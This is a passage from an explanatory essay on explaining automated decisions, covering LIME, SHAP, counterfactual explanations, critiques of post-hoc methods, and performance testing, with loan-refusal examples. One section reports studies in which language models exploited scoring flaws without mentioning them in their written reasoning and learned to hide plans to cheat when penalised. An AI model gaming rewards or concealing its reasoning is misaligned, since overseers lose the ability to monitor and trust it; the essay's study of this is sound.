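Compared with applicants who only just passed, she is 10 points short on income and 5 on employment, so income is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, she is 3 points short on income and 8 on employment, so employment is the main reason. Both answers are correct, and the trace is the same.

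From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data that the AI used to refuse a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes, according to Crosman (2026), *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, 2026, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*). A customer who sees her data can spot a wrong income figure without knowing anything about the model's calculations.

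### LIME

When a model is too complex to read, companies often turn to post-hoc methods for a short explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). It explains a single output in five steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the input, for example by changing numbers, deleting words or hiding parts of an image.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, so that copies closer to the original count more.
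4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one with few terms, to the results.
5. Present its coefficients as the explanation.

For example, in the small network described earlier, with x2 fixed at 1, the output is 7, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 as x1 goes from 0 to 6 in whole steps. To explain the output of 3 at x1 = 3, we fit a straight line to copies of the input, counting each copy equally to keep the arithmetic simple. With copies at 2, 3 and 4, the best line has a slope of 2, which equals the network's coefficient at x1 = 3. If we add copies at 1 and 5, the slope falls to 1. With all seven copies, it is about 0.57.

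The result therefore depends on what counts as "close", which the user or the software has to decide. A narrow range gives the effect of a small change, while a wide range averages over regions where the network behaves differently. Readers can't tell from the coefficient alone which of these they are getting.

### SHAP

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of cooperation. Each participant's share is the average change in the total when they join, taken over every possible order of joining.

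Suppose a model predicts that a loan applicant with late payments and a low income has a 34% risk of default. To leave an input out, SHAP replaces it with values from other people's records and averages the model's outputs:

| Applicant's own data in use | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Late payments | 18% |
| Income | 14% |
| Both | 34% |

If late payments come first, they raise the risk from 10% to 18%, or 8 points, and income then adds 16. If income comes first, it adds 4 points and late payments add 20. The average for late payments is (8 + 20) / 2 = 14 points, and for income (16 + 4) / 2 = 10 points. These add up to the full 24-point difference between this applicant's risk and the average risk.

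According to the table, an ordinary payment record would lower her risk from 34% to an average of 14%, a drop of 20 points. Late payments get only 14 points because the two inputs interact, and the Shapley rule splits the effect of the interaction equally between them.

The numbers also depend on which customers' records the lender uses to fill in missing inputs. If it uses only approved customers, the starting average may be 5% instead of 10%, which leaves 29 percentage points to divide among the inputs. Twenty inputs have over a million combinations to average, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample of combinations or use shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

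### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the input that would have led to a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). A program starts from the person's data x and a desired output y′, then searches for altered data x′ that make this sum as small as possible:

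λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part measures how far the model's output is from the desired output, y′, and d measures how much the data have changed. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. It then reports the difference between x and x′.

Suppose the lender approves risks of up to 15%. The search might find that the applicant's risk would be 12% with no late payments, or 15% with a monthly income of 5,000 euros instead of 2,000. Anyone with access to the model can check both statements by running it on the altered data. The statements are exactly true of that version of the model, but they don't describe how it calculates the risk.

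This is close to what the Court of Justice suggested for CK, and it gives the applicant something she can act on. But the lender can choose which of the two statements to send her, and neither is the only explanation. Following the advice may also fail, because if she changes jobs to earn more, her length of employment drops to zero, and the model may use that too.

### Do these methods describe the model?

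Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched everything the model computes would itself be the model, and nobody would need the original. This is a good argument against using a simple model to explain the whole of a complex one, but it doesn't apply to every statement about a single output. For example, "With no late payments, your risk would have been 12%" can be true without describing everything the model computes.

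A second objection is that these methods produce rationalisations. Babic, Gerke and colleagues call them "fool's gold" in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021), and Babic and Cohen extend the criticism to law in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023). People can't rely on a reason that played no part in the decision. For example, if a lender cites low income when the model mainly responded to late payments, the applicant may increase their income and still be refused.

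SHAP can mislead in this way even if the program calculates every value exactly. Suppose a credit score depends only on income, and three incomes are equally common:

| Monthly income | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 70 |
| 3,000 | 60 | 60 |
| 4,000 | 70 | 20 |

Both models have an average score of 50, so for someone who earns 3,000, SHAP gives income a value of +10 in both. Earning 4,000 would raise her score to 70 in model A but lower it to 20 in model B, and she can't tell from the SHAP value which would happen.

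Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this. Their result covers any method whose values add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, and whose values for the sum of two models are the sums of the values for each. SHAP has both properties. For flexible models such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at questions such as whether raising an input would raise the output. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens with real models. The researchers also suggest deciding on the question first and then running the model on the inputs that answer it, in this case an income of 4,000.

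*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) accepts that post-hoc explanations don't reproduce a model's process but defends their use, noting that science relies on idealised models that are literally false and that doctors trust colleagues whose explanations may not match how they reached a judgment. In one study it cites, radiologists who saw highlighted areas on chest x-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than those who saw only the model's output. They were also more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In another study, explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change.

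Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is mixed. Some studies found that explanations made people rely too much on a model or lowered the joint performance of people and model. In one study, people reported similar trust in a system whether its explanations were real or empty of information. Another found that some methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. Hatherley and colleagues suggest showing several explanations at once, or making doctors form their own judgment first.

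The comparison with science is only partly convincing. A physicist who ignores air resistance knows what she has left out and can estimate the error, but someone who receives a LIME coefficient usually doesn't know over what range of inputs it holds. Critics still go too far if they claim that any match between a LIME explanation and the model is due to chance, since LIME with a narrow range found the small network's coefficient exactly.

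The disagreement is partly about purpose. A method that helps radiologists on average is useful even if some of its explanations are wrong. An applicant disputing a refusal needs the explanation of her own case to be right, and the legal standards in Europe and the United States concern individual cases like hers.

For this reason, Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, would allow fully automated decisions only when people can interpret the model. He accepts that this sacrifices some accuracy. The loss is often small for credit records and similar tables, so it may be less than he assumes. But he bases his objection on methods that approximate a model, such as LIME and SHAP, and it is weaker against a counterfactual checked by running the model.

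### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike a SHAP value, this text is part of the process, because each token becomes input for the tokens that follow, so changing the reasoning can change the answer. But the text may not mention everything that affected the answer, because the model also has the original question as input and performs billions of calculations to produce each token.

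Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. The hint appeared in the model's reasoning in only 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. In another experiment, they trained a model on tasks where it could earn a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. After training, it exploited the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the tasks the flaw appeared in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

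The problem also occurs without planted hints, though less often. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether river B is longer than river A. Models sometimes answered "yes" to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. These figures count only one kind of inconsistency, so they don't show that the rest of the reasoning was complete.

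Training can make written reasoning less informative. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found that a model strongly penalised for writing about its plans to cheat learned to hide those plans and kept cheating. Google reported a similar effect in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), after accidentally applying a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning during training. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have underestimated how many shortcuts the model took. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

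A lender could send an applicant a language model's reasoning as the explanation for a refusal. It would be readable, but the lender would still have to check that it was accurate. If the reasoning mentions only income, the lender could remove the applicant's postcode and run the model again to see whether the answer changes. With sampling on, the lender would need many runs, because the answer can vary even when the input stays the same.

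### Testing in place of explaining

Some philosophers think a model's tested performance can justify using it even if nobody can explain its outputs. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. They had good evidence that it relieved pain, which mattered more to patients than the mechanism.

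By the same reasoning, an opaque model that makes fewer mistakes can be preferable to a readable one, since fully explaining each wrong diagnosis would not make up for the extra errors. Hatherley and colleagues add that information about a system's reliability, training data and known weak points can help a doctor justify following or overruling it. They also want hospitals to keep monitoring such systems after introducing them.

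Performance figures are less useful to someone who disputes a single decision. If a model is right about 95% of applicants, a rejected applicant still doesn't know whether she is one of the other 5%. She also can't correct a mistake in her data if nobody has shown her the data.

The tests also have to match the way people will use the model. Tests on past patients did not reveal the asthma problem in the pneumonia networks. A trial in which doctors used the predictions to decide whom to admit could have revealed it, but only by putting some patients with asthma at risk.
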